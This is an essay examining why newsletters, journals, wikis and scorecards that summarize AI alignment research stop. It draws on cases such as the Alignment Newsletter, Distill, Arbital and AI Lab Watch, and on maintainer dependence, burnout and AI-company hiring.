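# Why projects that summarize and organize AI alignment research stop

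## What these projects do and which ones have stopped

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems that may eventually outperform the people overseeing them. Some of this work is mathematics about idealized agents. Much of the rest consists of experiments on trained models, such as examining a neural network's inner workings or training a model on human judgments of its answers.

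Alignment research results are scattered across many places. Researchers post papers on arXiv, a public server for papers that need not be peer reviewed, and AI companies publish on their own blogs. Much of the debate takes place on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for alignment researchers, where posts range from finished results to half-formed ideas. One team that recently surveyed a year of technical safety work went through the alignment papers on arXiv, every Alignment Forum post and a year's worth of Twitter. The team collected about 800 links but still described its survey as shallow.

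In 2022, two researchers could find no good source on who was doing what in technical alignment, and why, "despite a clear need for it" (Thomas and Eli, 2022). Writing their own, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, took them about 75 hours. It covers two dozen groups and research agendas, from teams inside DeepMind to one person's summer project, though they warned that they knew little of the academic work. It also lists six earlier overviews and describes only one of them as yearly.

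A small number of people have tried to keep up with alignment research on everyone else's behalf, through newsletters, annual reviews, wikis, databases and scorecards. Many of their projects have stopped, and a lack of readers does not seem to be the common reason. The best known, a weekly digest called the Alignment Newsletter, grew from 889 subscribers in 2019 to 2,443 in 2021 without any push for publicity, and published its last issue in 2022.

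### Synthesis, curation and upkeep

These projects do two kinds of work. *Synthesis* combines many research results into one account, such as a literature review or an explanatory article. *Curation* selects, sorts and updates references to other people's work, as in a digest, database, resource list or scorecard.

In practice, curation and synthesis overlap. Rohin Shah, who ran the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished two kinds of summary in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021). Some of his summaries were "advertisements", which gave a paper's problem and results so that readers could decide whether to open it. Others were "explanations", which set out the key insights, explained jargon and added examples so that readers could skip the paper. An advertisement is curation with a short description, while an explanation is a small synthesis. Shah thought he had moved toward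 explanations over the years, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to a single topic. He also kept every summary in a searchable spreadsheet, which is a form of curation.

Synthesizing research is usually harder than summarizing it. Between 2016 and 2021, a pseudonymous writer called Larks published a yearly review of AI safety research for donors, starting with *2016 AI Risk Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, an admiring response to a later edition, calls summarizing a whole year's output heroic, but rates it as far easier than drawing coherent theses from the summaries about where the field was heading and where money might help, which Larks also did.

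A *maintainer* is a person whose continued work a project needs to stay current. Not every contributor is a maintainer, so a count of contributors can overstate how many people keep a project current. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), a notice from the Berkeley research center where Shah was then a doctoral student, reported eight active summarizers, all with the option of being paid. By 2021, nine people besides Shah could in theory contribute, but over half no longer wrote summaries, the rest wrote only occasionally, and Shah was producing most of the content himself.

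A *lapse* is the end of regular updating, whether the maintainer announces it, says nothing or calls it a pause. The old material may stay online and keep its readers. Lapses generally harm curation more than synthesis, because a list of who works on what soon becomes outdated, while a clear explanation of Bayes' theorem is just as good eight years later. For example, Thomas and Eli's overview includes the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024.

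### Four kinds of ending

An **announced closure** is the clearest kind of ending. Arbital tried to build a better Wikipedia for explanations, mainly of AI alignment and mathematics. Alexei Andreev, who built it with the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in *Arbital postmortem* (2018) that he was shutting down the company and giving its software to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that does alignment research, so readers knew that the project was over and who had what remained of it.

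In an **open-ended pause**, the maintainers stop work but leave open the possibility that the project will restart. Distill was an online machine learning journal known for interactive diagrams. In July 2021 its editors announced a one-year hiatus that "may be extended indefinitely" (Distill, 2021). They extended it, and Distill no longer takes submissions. The journal's front page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, now gives its years of operation as 2016 to 2021. AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the AI safety field, also paused. *Shutting Down AI Safety Support* made official an "indefinite pause" that had already lasted for some time. The notice calls it a pause because someone else might reopen the project one day.

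A project can also pause with an expected return date, though nobody can tell at the time whether it will resume. For about eight months, one writer summarized each week's top posts on LessWrong and the effective altruism (EA) forum, with backing from the research organization Rethink Priorities. When the writer took on a new role there, *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries* announced a break of four to six months while the organization rethought the format and hired a successor.

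**Silent staleness** is harder to see because nothing marks the date a project stopped. Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), the index of issues on LessWrong, shows how it can look from outside. In issue 172, titled "Sorry for the long hiatus!", Shah said he meant to resume the newsletter, though perhaps not weekly. One more issue followed, and its recording in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* dates from 21 July 2022. The index ends with that issue and includes no closing announcement.

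When a project stops, other people's lists of projects go out of date too. In autumn 2025, LessWrong's *Newsletters* page, edited by Multicore and Shah, still described the Alignment Newsletter as weekly, more than three years after its last issue. A newsletter directory listed Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI Lab Watch*, a scorecard and newsletter on the safety practices of AI companies, as "Active" and weekly nine months after the latest of its 20 issues.

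**Absorption** means that another site takes in the content, which can happen after any of the other endings, sometimes long afterward. Arbital's site stayed up after 2017 but decayed until nobody could log in and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In early 2025 the LessWrong team and MIRI moved its public pages and a fair number of its features to LessWrong, as the team explained in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. Yudkowsky alone had written roughly a quarter of a million words of those pages. LessWrong's own wiki has also moved more than once. *Wiki.lesswrong.com is live* announced a separate site for it, filled with pages from an earlier wiki on the hosting service Wikia, and the LessWrong team later moved pages from that site into the forum itself.

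### Ten projects

The table does not cover why projects stopped. Three of its entries need some introduction. Riedel and Deibel presented a catalog of research on the safety of transformative AI (TAI) in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They wanted the catalog to help donors compare organizations and to serve as a base for later projects, such as a review that would be kept up to date. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, wrote a numbered series of paper roundups on LessWrong. Stein-Perlman had introduced AI Lab Watch by mid-May 2024.

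A "c." marks an approximate year, not one confirmed from the project's own pages.

| Project | Start | Last regular update | Regular contributors | Source of money | Type of ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Newsletter | April 2018 | July 2022 (issue 173) | Shah, with up to nine others | Pay on offer to helpers from 2019; payer not confirmed | Silent staleness |
| Larks's annual reviews | 2016 | 2021 edition | 1 | None known | Silent staleness |
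| Arbital | January 2015 | 2017 | Team of up to 4; about a dozen regular writers at its height | $300,000 from about nine investors | Announced closure, later absorption |
| Distill (machine-learning journal, close to alignment but not part of it) | 2016 | July 2021 | Small editorial team; 4 people drafted the hiatus notice | Unpaid editors; funder not confirmed | Open-ended pause |
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | c. 2020 | Not confirmed | 2 | Not confirmed | Probably silent staleness |
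| AI Safety Support | c. 2021 | c. 2023 | Not confirmed | Charity; had applied for a grant | Open-ended pause |
| AI Lab Watch | By May 2024 | September 2025 (newsletter) | 1 | Free to read; funder not confirmed | Apparently silent staleness |
| Quintin Pope's paper roundups | 2022 | 2022 or 2023 | 1 | None known | Silent staleness |
| EA and LessWrong post summaries | c. 2022 | c. 2023, after about eight months | 1 writer, 1 narrator | Rethink Priorities | Pause, planned for 4–6 months |
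| LessWrong wiki | c. 2009 | c. 2020 | Volunteer editors; number not confirmed | Not confirmed | Absorption |

Distill is connected to alignment through the work of some of its people. Chris Olah, one of the four who drafted the hiatus notice, pioneered the "circuits" approach. As Thomas and Eli describe it, researchers pick out small parts of a network's computation and try to work out what each part does. The journal covered all of machine learning, though, and most of its readers may not have cared about alignment. The LessWrong wiki also covered more than alignment, and the post summaries covered whatever was popular on the two forums that week.

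### How far the evidence goes

Ten projects are too few for statistics, and they vary widely. A company with investors, a peer-reviewed journal and one person's yearly essay fail in different ways. The sample also leans toward projects that succeeded before they stopped, because a digest that ended after three issues with forty readers would probably not have been noticed and included. The table therefore contains little evidence about what prevents projects like these from becoming established.

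Where an explanation exists, the person who stopped usually wrote it. That person knows things that no outsider does, such as how tired they were. But they may also want to spare colleagues and funders, settle afterwards on the reason that makes the best story, or misremember what happened. Andreev opened his account of Arbital by warning that most of the events were at least a year old and that his dates were fuzzy, although three former colleagues had read the text before he posted it. His account is much fuller than that of any other project in the table that set out to cover alignment. The notice about AI Safety Support is only a few short paragraphs long, and its author published it that way because he expected that if he waited to write a longer explanation, it would never appear.

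Projects that stop without an announcement leave even less of a record, and there may be many of them. Before he agreed to work on Arbital, Andreev searched for earlier attempts to map out knowledge in software and found what he called "a huge graveyard of projects". Nearly all were inactive, and most had been hobby projects. Maintainers who burn out seem less likely to write a postmortem than those who leave for a better job, though nobody has measured this. If so, the written record understates how often burnout ends projects.

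Projects that are still running help test explanations for why others lapsed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight of ten lapsed projects had a single maintainer and that eight of ten living projects do too. Having a single maintainer would then not distinguish the two groups. Some one-person projects have lasted. Jack Clark's *Import AI*, a newsletter on AI research in general, had reached issue 421 by 2025 under one author, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has kept up a numbered series of AI posts for years under his name alone. Neither is a perfect match, because both writers cover AI as a whole and can skip an alignment paper without failing their readers, while a database that aims to be comprehensive cannot. Still, any explanation for the lapses in the table has to account for why these two continued.

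## Dependence on one maintainer, and what happens when that person takes another job

Half of the ten projects in the table relied on a single writer, so an obvious explanation for their lapses is that the writer moved on. Software engineers measure this dependence with the *truck factor*, the smallest number of people whose departure would stop a project. The name refers to programmers being hit by a truck, though in practice people mostly leave because they take another job or are tired of the work.

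A project with a truck factor of one lasts only as long as one person is able and willing to continue, but that can be a long time. Jack Clark has written Import AI alone for years, and it has outlasted Arbital and Distill, which both had teams.

### How much extra maintainers help

Suppose that a project starts with k maintainers, that each of them leaves in any given year with probability p, and that nobody replaces those who go. Suppose also that the departures are independent, so that one person leaving makes no difference to the others. A given maintainer is still there after n years with probability (1 − p)^n, and has left with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. The project has nobody left only if all k people have gone. The chance of that is:

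(1 − (1 − p)^n)^k

If a maintainer has a probability p = 0.3 of leaving each year, the average stay is a little over three years. The 0.3 is invented, since nobody seems to have measured the rate for alignment projects. After three years, the chance that a lone maintainer has left is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. With three maintainers, the chance that all have left is the cube of that, or about 28%.

Real departures are often linked, though. Maintainers may share a grant that runs out, or work for an institute that closes. If one of them organizes everything, the others may leave soon after that person does. The last column of the table below shows roughly how much this matters if there is a 15% chance each year that a single event removes everyone at once. In years without such an event, each person has about an 18% chance of leaving, which keeps each person's total yearly risk at 30%.

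| Maintainers at the start | Chance that none remains after three years, independent departures | Same, partly linked departures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 43% | 51% |
| 3 | 28% | 44% |
| 5 | 12% | 40% |

Adding two maintainers reduces the risk much less when one event can make everyone leave than when people leave independently, and adding more hardly helps. Even a project with a hundred maintainers would have a 39% chance of losing them all within three years, because that is the chance of at least one such event.

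Replacing maintainers who leave makes a bigger difference than starting with more of them. If a team of three recruits enough people at the start of every year to return to three, it runs out of people only when all three leave in the same year. If departures are independent, the chance of that is 2.7% a year, or about 8% over three years. Without recruitment, the same team's three-year chance of running out of people is 28%.

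The formula also assumes that any maintainer can keep the project going alone. A digest with eight occasional summarizers still has k = 1 if one editor chooses the papers, checks the drafts and writes any missing summaries.

### What happens to open-source software

Open-source software provides a much larger sample than alignment does, because the hosting site GitHub records who changed which file and when. Guilherme Avelino and colleagues used these records to study 133 popular projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (2016). They identified each file's main authors, then removed the most important authors one at a time until more than half of the files had no main author left. The number removed is the project's truck factor, and it was one or two for about 65% of the projects. Dependence on very few people is therefore normal even among successful projects, so it cannot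 by itself explain why some of them stop.

A later study by Avelino and colleagues, *On the Abandonment and Survival of Open Source Projects* (2019), examined what happens after a project's key developers leave. Of 1,932 popular GitHub projects, 315 (16%) had lost all the developers who made up their truck factor. New core developers took over 128 of those projects, so 41% survived. The other 187 were about 10% of the whole sample.

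The 41% survival rate is high compared with that of the alignment projects. In the table of ten, Arbital's pages and the LessWrong wiki moved to new sites, but no new writer is known to have continued the Alignment Newsletter, Larks's reviews or AI Lab Watch under the same name. The comparison is unfair to the alignment projects because the table includes only those that had stopped. Still, there are reasons to expect rescue to be rarer for a digest than for software.

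One difference between software and research digests is that users often need the software. Avelino and colleagues surveyed developers who had rescued abandoned projects and found that their main motive was their own use of the software. A programmer whose product relies on an abandoned library has to fix or replace it, while a researcher whose favorite digest stops can go back to reading abstracts, which is only less convenient.

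Someone who takes over a newsletter gets its archive and subscriber list but still has to read the new papers and write the next issue from scratch, while a developer who takes over a software project gets code that already runs and may need only small repairs.

The rescuers in the survey named lack of time and the difficulty of getting permission to change the original repository as their main obstacles, and the two kinds of work probably share these barriers. Someone willing to take over a newsletter faces a similar permission problem, because they can copy the format but cannot write to the subscribers without the founder's help.

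### How the Alignment Newsletter came to depend on Rohin Shah

The Alignment Newsletter had a single maintainer partly by accident. At a seminar at CHAI, Shah's research center in Berkeley, someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah already had a system for this, so he offered to do it himself. He was also summarizing papers for his own notes, so he added short summaries for his colleagues. He tried the digest out within the center for just under two months before the first public issue in April 2018. Taking turns would have spread the work across several people, though it might also have produced a worse newsletter.

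A year later, each issue took Shah about 15 hours. He estimated that he had put 700 to 800 hours of his own time into the newsletter. He would have spent some of that time reading and summarizing papers anyway, but 300 to 400 hours were extra. Those extra hours were comparable to the time he had spent on two of his research projects combined, including the resulting papers, blog posts and talks.

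That comparison is a way to estimate the newsletter's *opportunity cost*, the value of the best other use of the maintainer's time. For people like Shah, that use is usually original research.

The newsletter took more of Shah's time away from other things as its first year went on, although the hours per issue stayed about the same. At the beginning, he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit, and the newsletter added only 4 or 5 hours a week. By April 2019 he felt less need to read so widely, and it added 8 to 10. On those figures, the share of his newsletter time that served only the newsletter rose from about 30% to about 60%. Other maintainers who start a digest while learning a field may well go through the same change. The digest adds little to the reading they would do anyway while they are beginners, and more once they know the subject, which is also when their summaries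 become most valuable to others.

Shah tried to share the work. Richard Ngo volunteered to write summaries in September 2018 and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterward, but together they contributed only 2 to 5 hours an issue. In the summer of 2019 the newsletter slipped to once every two weeks. Shah called for contributors, admitting that he could not currently produce a normal-length issue every week, and six more people joined. By that September, CHAI reported that the newsletter had a formal application process, standardized procedures and a separate publisher, Georg Arndt, who took over that job from Shah.

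The expansion met its original aim. The newsletter returned to a weekly schedule, Shah spent less time on it, and training the new writers was easier than he had expected. Most of them wrote a fair number of good summaries before they effectively left. By 2021 Arndt and Sawyer Bernath were handling publication and organization, Robert Miles was recording the podcast, and Xiaohu Zhu had offered to translate issues into Mandarin. Including the nine possible summarizers, about a dozen people besides Shah had some part in the project over time.

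Shah had expected writers to drift away and knew he would have to find new ones periodically, but he decided not to. The newsletter now covered fewer papers and focused more on his own views, so he had less use for a team that could cover more ground. He asked readers to see his decision as a choice to end a successful program. He remained open to new writers if they could commit to about 20 summaries at the outset.

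In the model's terms, Shah stopped replacing the people who left. It is doubtful that the team ever included many people who could run the newsletter, because no account describes anyone else running it, even temporarily. Helpers took over tasks such as publishing an issue or summarizing a paper, but Shah still decided what alignment researchers ought to know.

Shah's opinions made him even harder to replace. In 2019 he thought they were probably the key feature of the Alignment Newsletter. He argued that people who write a paper tend to believe in it, so readers benefit from the view of a researcher who did not do the work. He also suspected that strong opinions helped to explain the success of Import AI. If he was right, opinions draw readers to a digest but also tie it to one person. Subscribers would have been reading someone else's judgments even if a successor had kept the newsletter's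 name and format.

### The end of the newsletter

After a break of several months, Shah published issue 172 of the Alignment Newsletter on 5 July 2022. It contained only announcements, mostly of job openings. He explained that he had been very busy and had not found the time, and added that, realistically, he was also "a bit tired of writing it and so lacked motivation". Issue 173, the last, came out later that month and contained paper summaries again.

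His explanation covers the gap before issue 172, so applying it to the silence after issue 173 is a guess, though a reasonable one. Being busy and being tired are also hard to separate, because people are more likely to keep up a task through a busy month if they enjoy it than if it has become a chore.

Shah had once planned for a more orderly end. When he started the newsletter, he privately committed to at least six months. He later changed this to a rolling three-month commitment, as long as most other people still found the newsletter valuable. If he decided to stop, he would keep writing for three more months and use that time to decide what should happen to it. He thought it was bad for a project's quality to rise and fall with its founder's motivation. He also worried that readers who had seen several newsletters fizzle out would be slower to subscribe to the next person's.

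Shah's index of issues contains no notice of such a period, perhaps because the plan required a decision to stop. Someone who intends to write the next issue when things calm down never has to make that decision, so the period never begins.

The lapse also affected projects that other people had built on the newsletter. One issue of the Alignment Newsletter recommended AI Safety Papers, an app by Ozzie Gooen for browsing a database of safety research. As far as Shah knew, the app contained every article from the newsletter up to a certain date, with the summaries, but it did not update automatically. The newsletter's podcast ended when the written edition did. In May 2026, Shah's profile on the effective altruism forum still described him, in the present tense, as writing up recent work in the Alignment Newsletter.

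### Whether AI laboratories absorb the maintainers

Shah now has one of the most senior safety jobs in the industry. In June 2026 the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced him as head of AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can). This suggests a possible explanation for why the newsletter ended, and perhaps why others did. AI companies want to hire people who keep up with the research and explain it well, and people who take those jobs have better-paid and more urgent work to do.

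Shah had made part of this argument in 2019, when he was still a student. A reader proposed that someone maintain an open and exhaustive database of AI safety research. Shah agreed that it would be valuable, but suspected that a full-time researcher like him would do more good through extra research than by "writing summaries of everything". He objected only to summarizing everything. His best guess at the time was that the newsletter was worth the effort, and he planned to keep adding links to the database even for papers he had no time to summarize.

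The same reader wondered whether a company like DeepMind or OpenAI might already keep such a database in-house. Shah was 95% confident that no one did. So there was little reason to expect companies that hired the people tracking the literature to take over that work.

Shah's newsletter continued after he took the job at DeepMind. The Effective Altruism Forum's page about the newsletter already described him as a DeepMind researcher on 17 April 2021, and more than two dozen issues appeared after that. The audience was still growing too, and had passed 2,600 subscribers by the end of 2021, according to the page's edit history.

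His output fell during this period. The newsletter had 145 issues in its first three years, or about nine every ten weeks. It had 28 in the 67 weeks from its third anniversary to the last issue, or about four every ten weeks. This pattern is consistent with a new job gradually taking time away from the newsletter.

Other explanations also fit. Shah had fallen more than a week behind in early 2019 and moved to a fortnightly schedule that summer, well before he joined DeepMind. He recovered with the help of a batch of new contributors, and in 2021 he chose not to recruit another. A university job might have had a similar effect to the one at DeepMind. Doctoral students are supposed to read widely and usually control their own hours, while few full-time jobs of any kind leave 15 hours a week for a newsletter. The record is not enough to separate the effect of working at an AI company from the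 effect of finishing a PhD.

Clark's career is the clearest evidence that people can keep doing this kind of work after taking a company job. He wrote Import AI while he worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which was presumably at least as distracting as joining DeepMind's safety team, and he was still publishing the newsletter in May 2026.

A likely difference is how well each newsletter fitted its author's job. Clark worked mainly on policy and communication, which largely involves following the whole field and explaining it to outsiders. Shah's job was technical research, and the newsletter took time away from it. Clark can also cover whatever interests him in a given week, so when he is busy he can write a shorter issue instead of skipping one. This explanation is a guess from two cases, but if it is right, taking a company job should end a digest when the digest is a sideline,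 but not when it overlaps with the job.

Some writers choose not to join companies. *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), a post in the AI newsletter Interconnects, says that joining a laboratory or a well-paying startup would be a much simpler path for its writer and his family, but that it has "never felt like the right thing to do". He hopes to write full-time in a few years. He evidently feels drawn to such jobs, which supports the idea that companies attract people who do this work.

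At least two of the ten lapsed projects, the Alignment Newsletter and Distill, had a maintainer who joined an AI company before the lapse. Chris Olah, a founding editor of Distill, joined OpenAI in 2018 and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, the year the journal paused. But Distill kept running for about three years after he joined OpenAI, and its editors wrote mainly about burnout. The writer of the weekly forum summaries stopped on taking a new role at the nonprofit that backed them. No explanation has turned up for why Larks and Quintin Pope stopped. There is more support for the broader claim that one-person projects are vulnerable whenever the maintainer's main job changes than for the claim that they lapse because the maintainer joins an AI company, although the broader claim rests on only a few cases.

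### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies is a useful test of the two claims because he also moved on, but not to a laboratory. He launched the site on 30 April 2024. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024) presents his list of actions that the leading AI companies could take to improve safety, and his evaluations of several companies against it. He described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and unaffiliated with any organization, and said he ran it alone. Michael Keenan had done most of the web development, but Stein-Perlman did the research and made the judgments.

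Readers welcomed it. One commented that people had discussed the idea for a while but nobody had been willing to go through the pain of building the site.

In the launch post, Stein-Perlman said he was looking for advice, collaborators and an institutional home. He said feedback would help determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the project or would "mostly drop it", but he promised to keep the site up to date either way. That promise would be hard to keep over the long run if he mostly dropped the project, because updating a scorecard takes continued effort from someone who follows the companies closely.

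The discussion under the post gives a sense of how much expertise a volunteer would need to take over such a scorecard. One reader thought the site gave OpenAI too little credit for promising 20% of its computing power to a team working on the safety of very advanced AI. Stein-Perlman replied that the promise covered 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and that this might be quite small by 2027 if total computing power kept growing exponentially. Another reader believed Google had better information security than its rivals. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but knew of no objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it.

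He was also unsure what the project was for. He had wanted it to attract attention, realized some weeks before the launch that it was not on track to do so, and launched it anyway, largely to find out whether he should continue. When readers urged him to make a simpler version for the public, he answered that it would be costly and imperfect and that he expected someone else to make one soon. A commenter replied that improving the existing site was probably better than waiting for another, and thought the site could get public attention if he found it an institutional home.

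Regular updating ended in September 2025, about 17 months after the launch. Stein-Perlman's forum posts suggest that his attention had started to shift before then. He posted 15 times in the eight months of 2024 after the launch, mostly about AI companies and their safety policies, but only three times in the first eight months of 2025. His next two posts, in October and December 2025, were about political donations and the tax treatment of charitable gifts. Forum posts are only a loose guide, because he also had the site and its newsletter to write for.

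By September 2026, Stein-Perlman's profile described his work as prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy, which means helping to decide where donors who care about the long-term future should give. It listed ailabwatch.org among his previous work. He gives no reason for the change in the profile. Several possible reasons would fit the launch post: lack of money, lack of attention, a better opportunity, or a judgment that the scorecard was not influencing the companies.

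This case gives only limited support to the broader claim about job changes, because Stein-Perlman spent most of his working time on AI Lab Watch when he launched it, rather than running it as a sideline. When he turned to other work, he had no colleague to continue the project. He had identified this problem on the first day, when he asked for collaborators and an institutional home.

### Editing a digest from inside a company

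A maintainer who keeps going after joining an AI company creates a different problem, because readers may wonder whose views they are getting. A reader raised this worry in 2019 with Shah, who was still at Berkeley but would be working at DeepMind within about two years. The reader suggested giving the newsletter a more formal structure, either as a small independent publisher or within an existing organization, and preferred independence because subscribers would have less reason to suspect spin from DeepMind or any other organization. Shah thought that setting up an organization meant a high fixed cost for little benefit.

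Shah disclosed this conflict of interest. Issues from this period carried a note that he worked at DeepMind and that the newsletter represented his personal views, not his employer's. Readers of a note like that know about the conflict, but still have to work out whether it affects the choice of papers.

The last issue, titled "Recent language model results from DeepMind", shows why that is hard to judge. Five of the six papers and posts it summarized came from the company. This could look like promotion, but any editor catching up after a long break might have chosen the same papers, because DeepMind had recently published several important results on language models, including a widely influential finding that existing models were too large for the amount of data used to train them. Shah also reported that without special instructions, DeepMind's larger models produced more toxic replies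 to toxic users, and the issue advertised jobs at Anthropic, a competitor.

When Shah started the newsletter, before he had any connection to DeepMind, he decided to avoid strong criticism of particular pieces of research. He expressed sharper disagreements elsewhere, such as in person or on the Alignment Forum. The lack of harsh words about DeepMind in 2022 therefore does not show whether his employer put pressure on him.

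Clark is in a similar position but has a larger stake, because he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies he covers. He also covers the others. An issue of Import AI published after Anthropic's founding explains a paper from OpenAI, his former employer and now a rival, and presents its main finding favorably. But one favorable write-up is weak evidence that his coverage is unbiased. The most important bias would be in what an editor leaves out, and detecting it would require comparing several years of issues with a neutral list of the important papers. Nobody appears to have done this for either newsletter.

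How serious the conflict is depends on what the project does. Readers of a paper digest can check its summaries against the papers, and they may accept a disclosed affiliation in exchange for a well-informed editor. The conflict is much more serious for a scorecard that ranks companies on safety. Few readers would trust AI Lab Watch if one of the companies it grades employed its only author, however honest that author was. If Stein-Perlman had joined one of them, he would probably have had to give up the site or find someone outside to run it. He has argued in a forum comment that basic science, and work meant to make people more willing to pay for safety, are best done outside the leading AI companies.

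## Volunteer burnout and standards that could not be kept up

Distill had a team of editors, so losing one maintainer cannot by itself explain why it stopped. When the editors paused the journal in July 2021, they wrote that several of its volunteers had burned out. A founder of Arbital also burned out, and Shah was a bit tired of writing his newsletter. Distill's editors also tried to work out what had caused the burnout, and part of their explanation can be checked against a progress report from three years before the pause.

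### Why an editor would spend 50 hours on someone else's article

Chris Olah and Shan Carter, then both at Google Brain, formally launched Distill in March 2017, after publishing four articles informally in 2016. Its interactive diagrams let readers, for instance, change an algorithm's settings and watch the result. The journal became especially important to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, because it published much of the early circuits research. Sam Greydanus, a Distill author who later helped draft the hiatus notice, wrote in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2020) that he often learned as much from one Distill paper as from ten conference papers.

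Olah and Carter explain the thinking behind the journal in *Research Debt* (2017). A writer only has to explain an idea once, but every reader has to work to understand it. If N researchers try to follow each other's work, the effort required of each is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of explaining one's own ideas and b is the effort of understanding one colleague's. As the field grows, bN comes to dominate, so it makes sense to put more work into explaining. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save almost 30 hours in total.

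Distill told prospective authors that tens of thousands of people read its articles. For an article with 30,000 readers, saving each reader six seconds makes up for 50 hours of editing. That is a strong case for careful editing, but it gives an editor no obvious place to stop, because almost any improvement saves readers more time than it takes to make. The calculation also leaves out the fact that Distill's editors were unpaid volunteers with research jobs.

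### A popular journal with overloaded editors

In August 2018, Distill (2018) reported more than a million unique readers and 2.9 million views. Its 12 papers averaged 23 citations each, which would have put it in the top 2% of journals in a standard index. The editors called that comparison somewhat unfair, since a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential papers.

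The same report described the editors as "severely over-capacity". They knew that most researchers lacked the design skills for a Distill article, so they had offered help that could take 20 to 80 hours per article. As a result, some authors waited a long time for a decision. The editors had also announced a prize for good explanations and received 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long. They had no good process for judging the submissions and had not yet awarded the prize, a delay they attributed partly to perfectionism.

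The published papers account for little of this load. Olah or Carter was an author of eight of the 12. At 80 hours each, helping with the other four would have taken several editors at most 320 hours in total, over about two years. Shah spent more than twice that long on his newsletter in its first year. Some of the eight may have started as other people's projects, because editors who helped a great deal were sometimes offered co-authorship. But much of the work probably went into submissions that never appeared and the editors' own articles. Readers and funders could not see most of this work.

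To try to fix the problem, the editors dropped the mentorship policy and decided to consider only complete articles, as submitted. They arranged for temporary outside editors to handle conflicts of interest, and Arvind Satyanarayan, a data visualization specialist, joined the team, but all the positions remained unpaid. The editors also hoped to expand slowly into other disciplines, with two editors for each new subject so that none would depend on a single person.

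Distill published more papers after these changes. The counts below come from *Distill 2017* and the lists for 2018 through 2021 in ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers.

| Year | Papers | Papers with Olah as an author |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 2 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 |
| 2019 | 8 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 6 |
| 2021 | 10 | 6 |

The rise in the table just before Distill paused does not mean that its editors were handling more and more independent submissions. Many of the later papers were short pieces in two series, one on circuits and one on self-organizing systems. Distill's own list of articles counts each series once. Counted that way, and excluding the hiatus notice, the journal published eight items in 2019, seven in 2020 and three in 2021. Two of those three came out after the notice, which had exempted papers already under review.

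### Conflicting goals and unachievable goals

In the hiatus notice, the Distill editors named two risk factors for burnout. The first was conflicting goals. An editor might spend weeks helping an author and then have to decide whether to reject the article, which both found difficult. Co-authorship would have rewarded the editor for that work, but a co-author cannot judge the paper independently.

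The editors also wanted to publish their own articles. Few people were both interested in machine learning and good at interactive explanation, and many of those who were had already joined the team. Critics took these articles as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors. They had some grounds for suspicion, since Olah wrote or co-wrote 18 of the 39 papers in the table. The editors replied that each of their articles took an immense amount of work and that many silent readers were probably glad to have them. Even so, they held back several that they thought readers would have valued.

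The second risk factor was unachievable goals. In the early years, volunteers often spent 50 hours or more bringing a submission up to the standard they wanted, about as much work as writing a short article themselves. They could not keep this up and constantly felt they were falling short. They also had trouble deciding how much help they owed authors. A volunteer who promises an outstanding article, rather than a fixed amount of help such as two rounds of comments, may never feel finished.

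The editors cite no research for either factor, but occupational psychologists have studied both. They call incompatible demands within one job "role conflict", and they commonly find more exhaustion among people who report more role conflict or a heavier workload. Much of this research relies on surveys that ask about stress and exhaustion at the same time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Most of it also concerns employees, and volunteers may differ. They can leave without losing income, but they often care a lot about the work and may feel guilty about doing less of it.

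The 2018 reforms are a rough test of whether long hours of mentoring were the whole problem. If they were, dropping the mentorship policy should have relieved the burnout. By 2021 the editors had cut back on mentoring, but each article still required significant work and burnout continued. The cuts may have been too small, or too late for people who were already worn out. The editors may also have changed the policy without lowering their own expectations. That would fit the second risk factor, since an editor who wants every article to be outstanding will feel just as inadequate after 20 hours of help as after 50, or perhaps more.

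The conflict between helping and rejecting authors is harder to assess, because editors at ordinary journals face a mild version of it and most of those journals keep going. Distill's editors, however, gave authors an unusual amount of help. An editor can reject a paper without much regret after writing two pages of comments, but doing so must be far harder after spending a week redrawing its diagrams.

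The editors were also explaining their own exhaustion in hindsight and may have left out other causes. For example, their notice does not discuss Olah's move to Anthropic. Helping to start a company could have made an already tiring volunteer role impossible, though the overload of 2018 came well before that move.

### The academic credit that did not arrive

The editors had accepted the burdens of running a peer-reviewed journal so that explanations and unusual formats would count as research contributions in their own right. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter argued that many people wanted to explain research but had no career path, because their colleagues did not see explanation as a real contribution. Researchers who made something unusual, such as an interactive diagram, often had to write a conventional paper around it, which Distill called a "proxy paper", to get any credit. Nielsen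 (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, said in the announcement *Distill* that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and that this would help authors receive academic credit.

After four years, Distill's editors no longer believed this theory. Publishing an interactive article in a journal makes a difference only to institutions that would ignore it on a personal website but respect it in a journal, and the editors concluded that there were few of these. More liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while more conservative ones didn't, even when Distill had published them.

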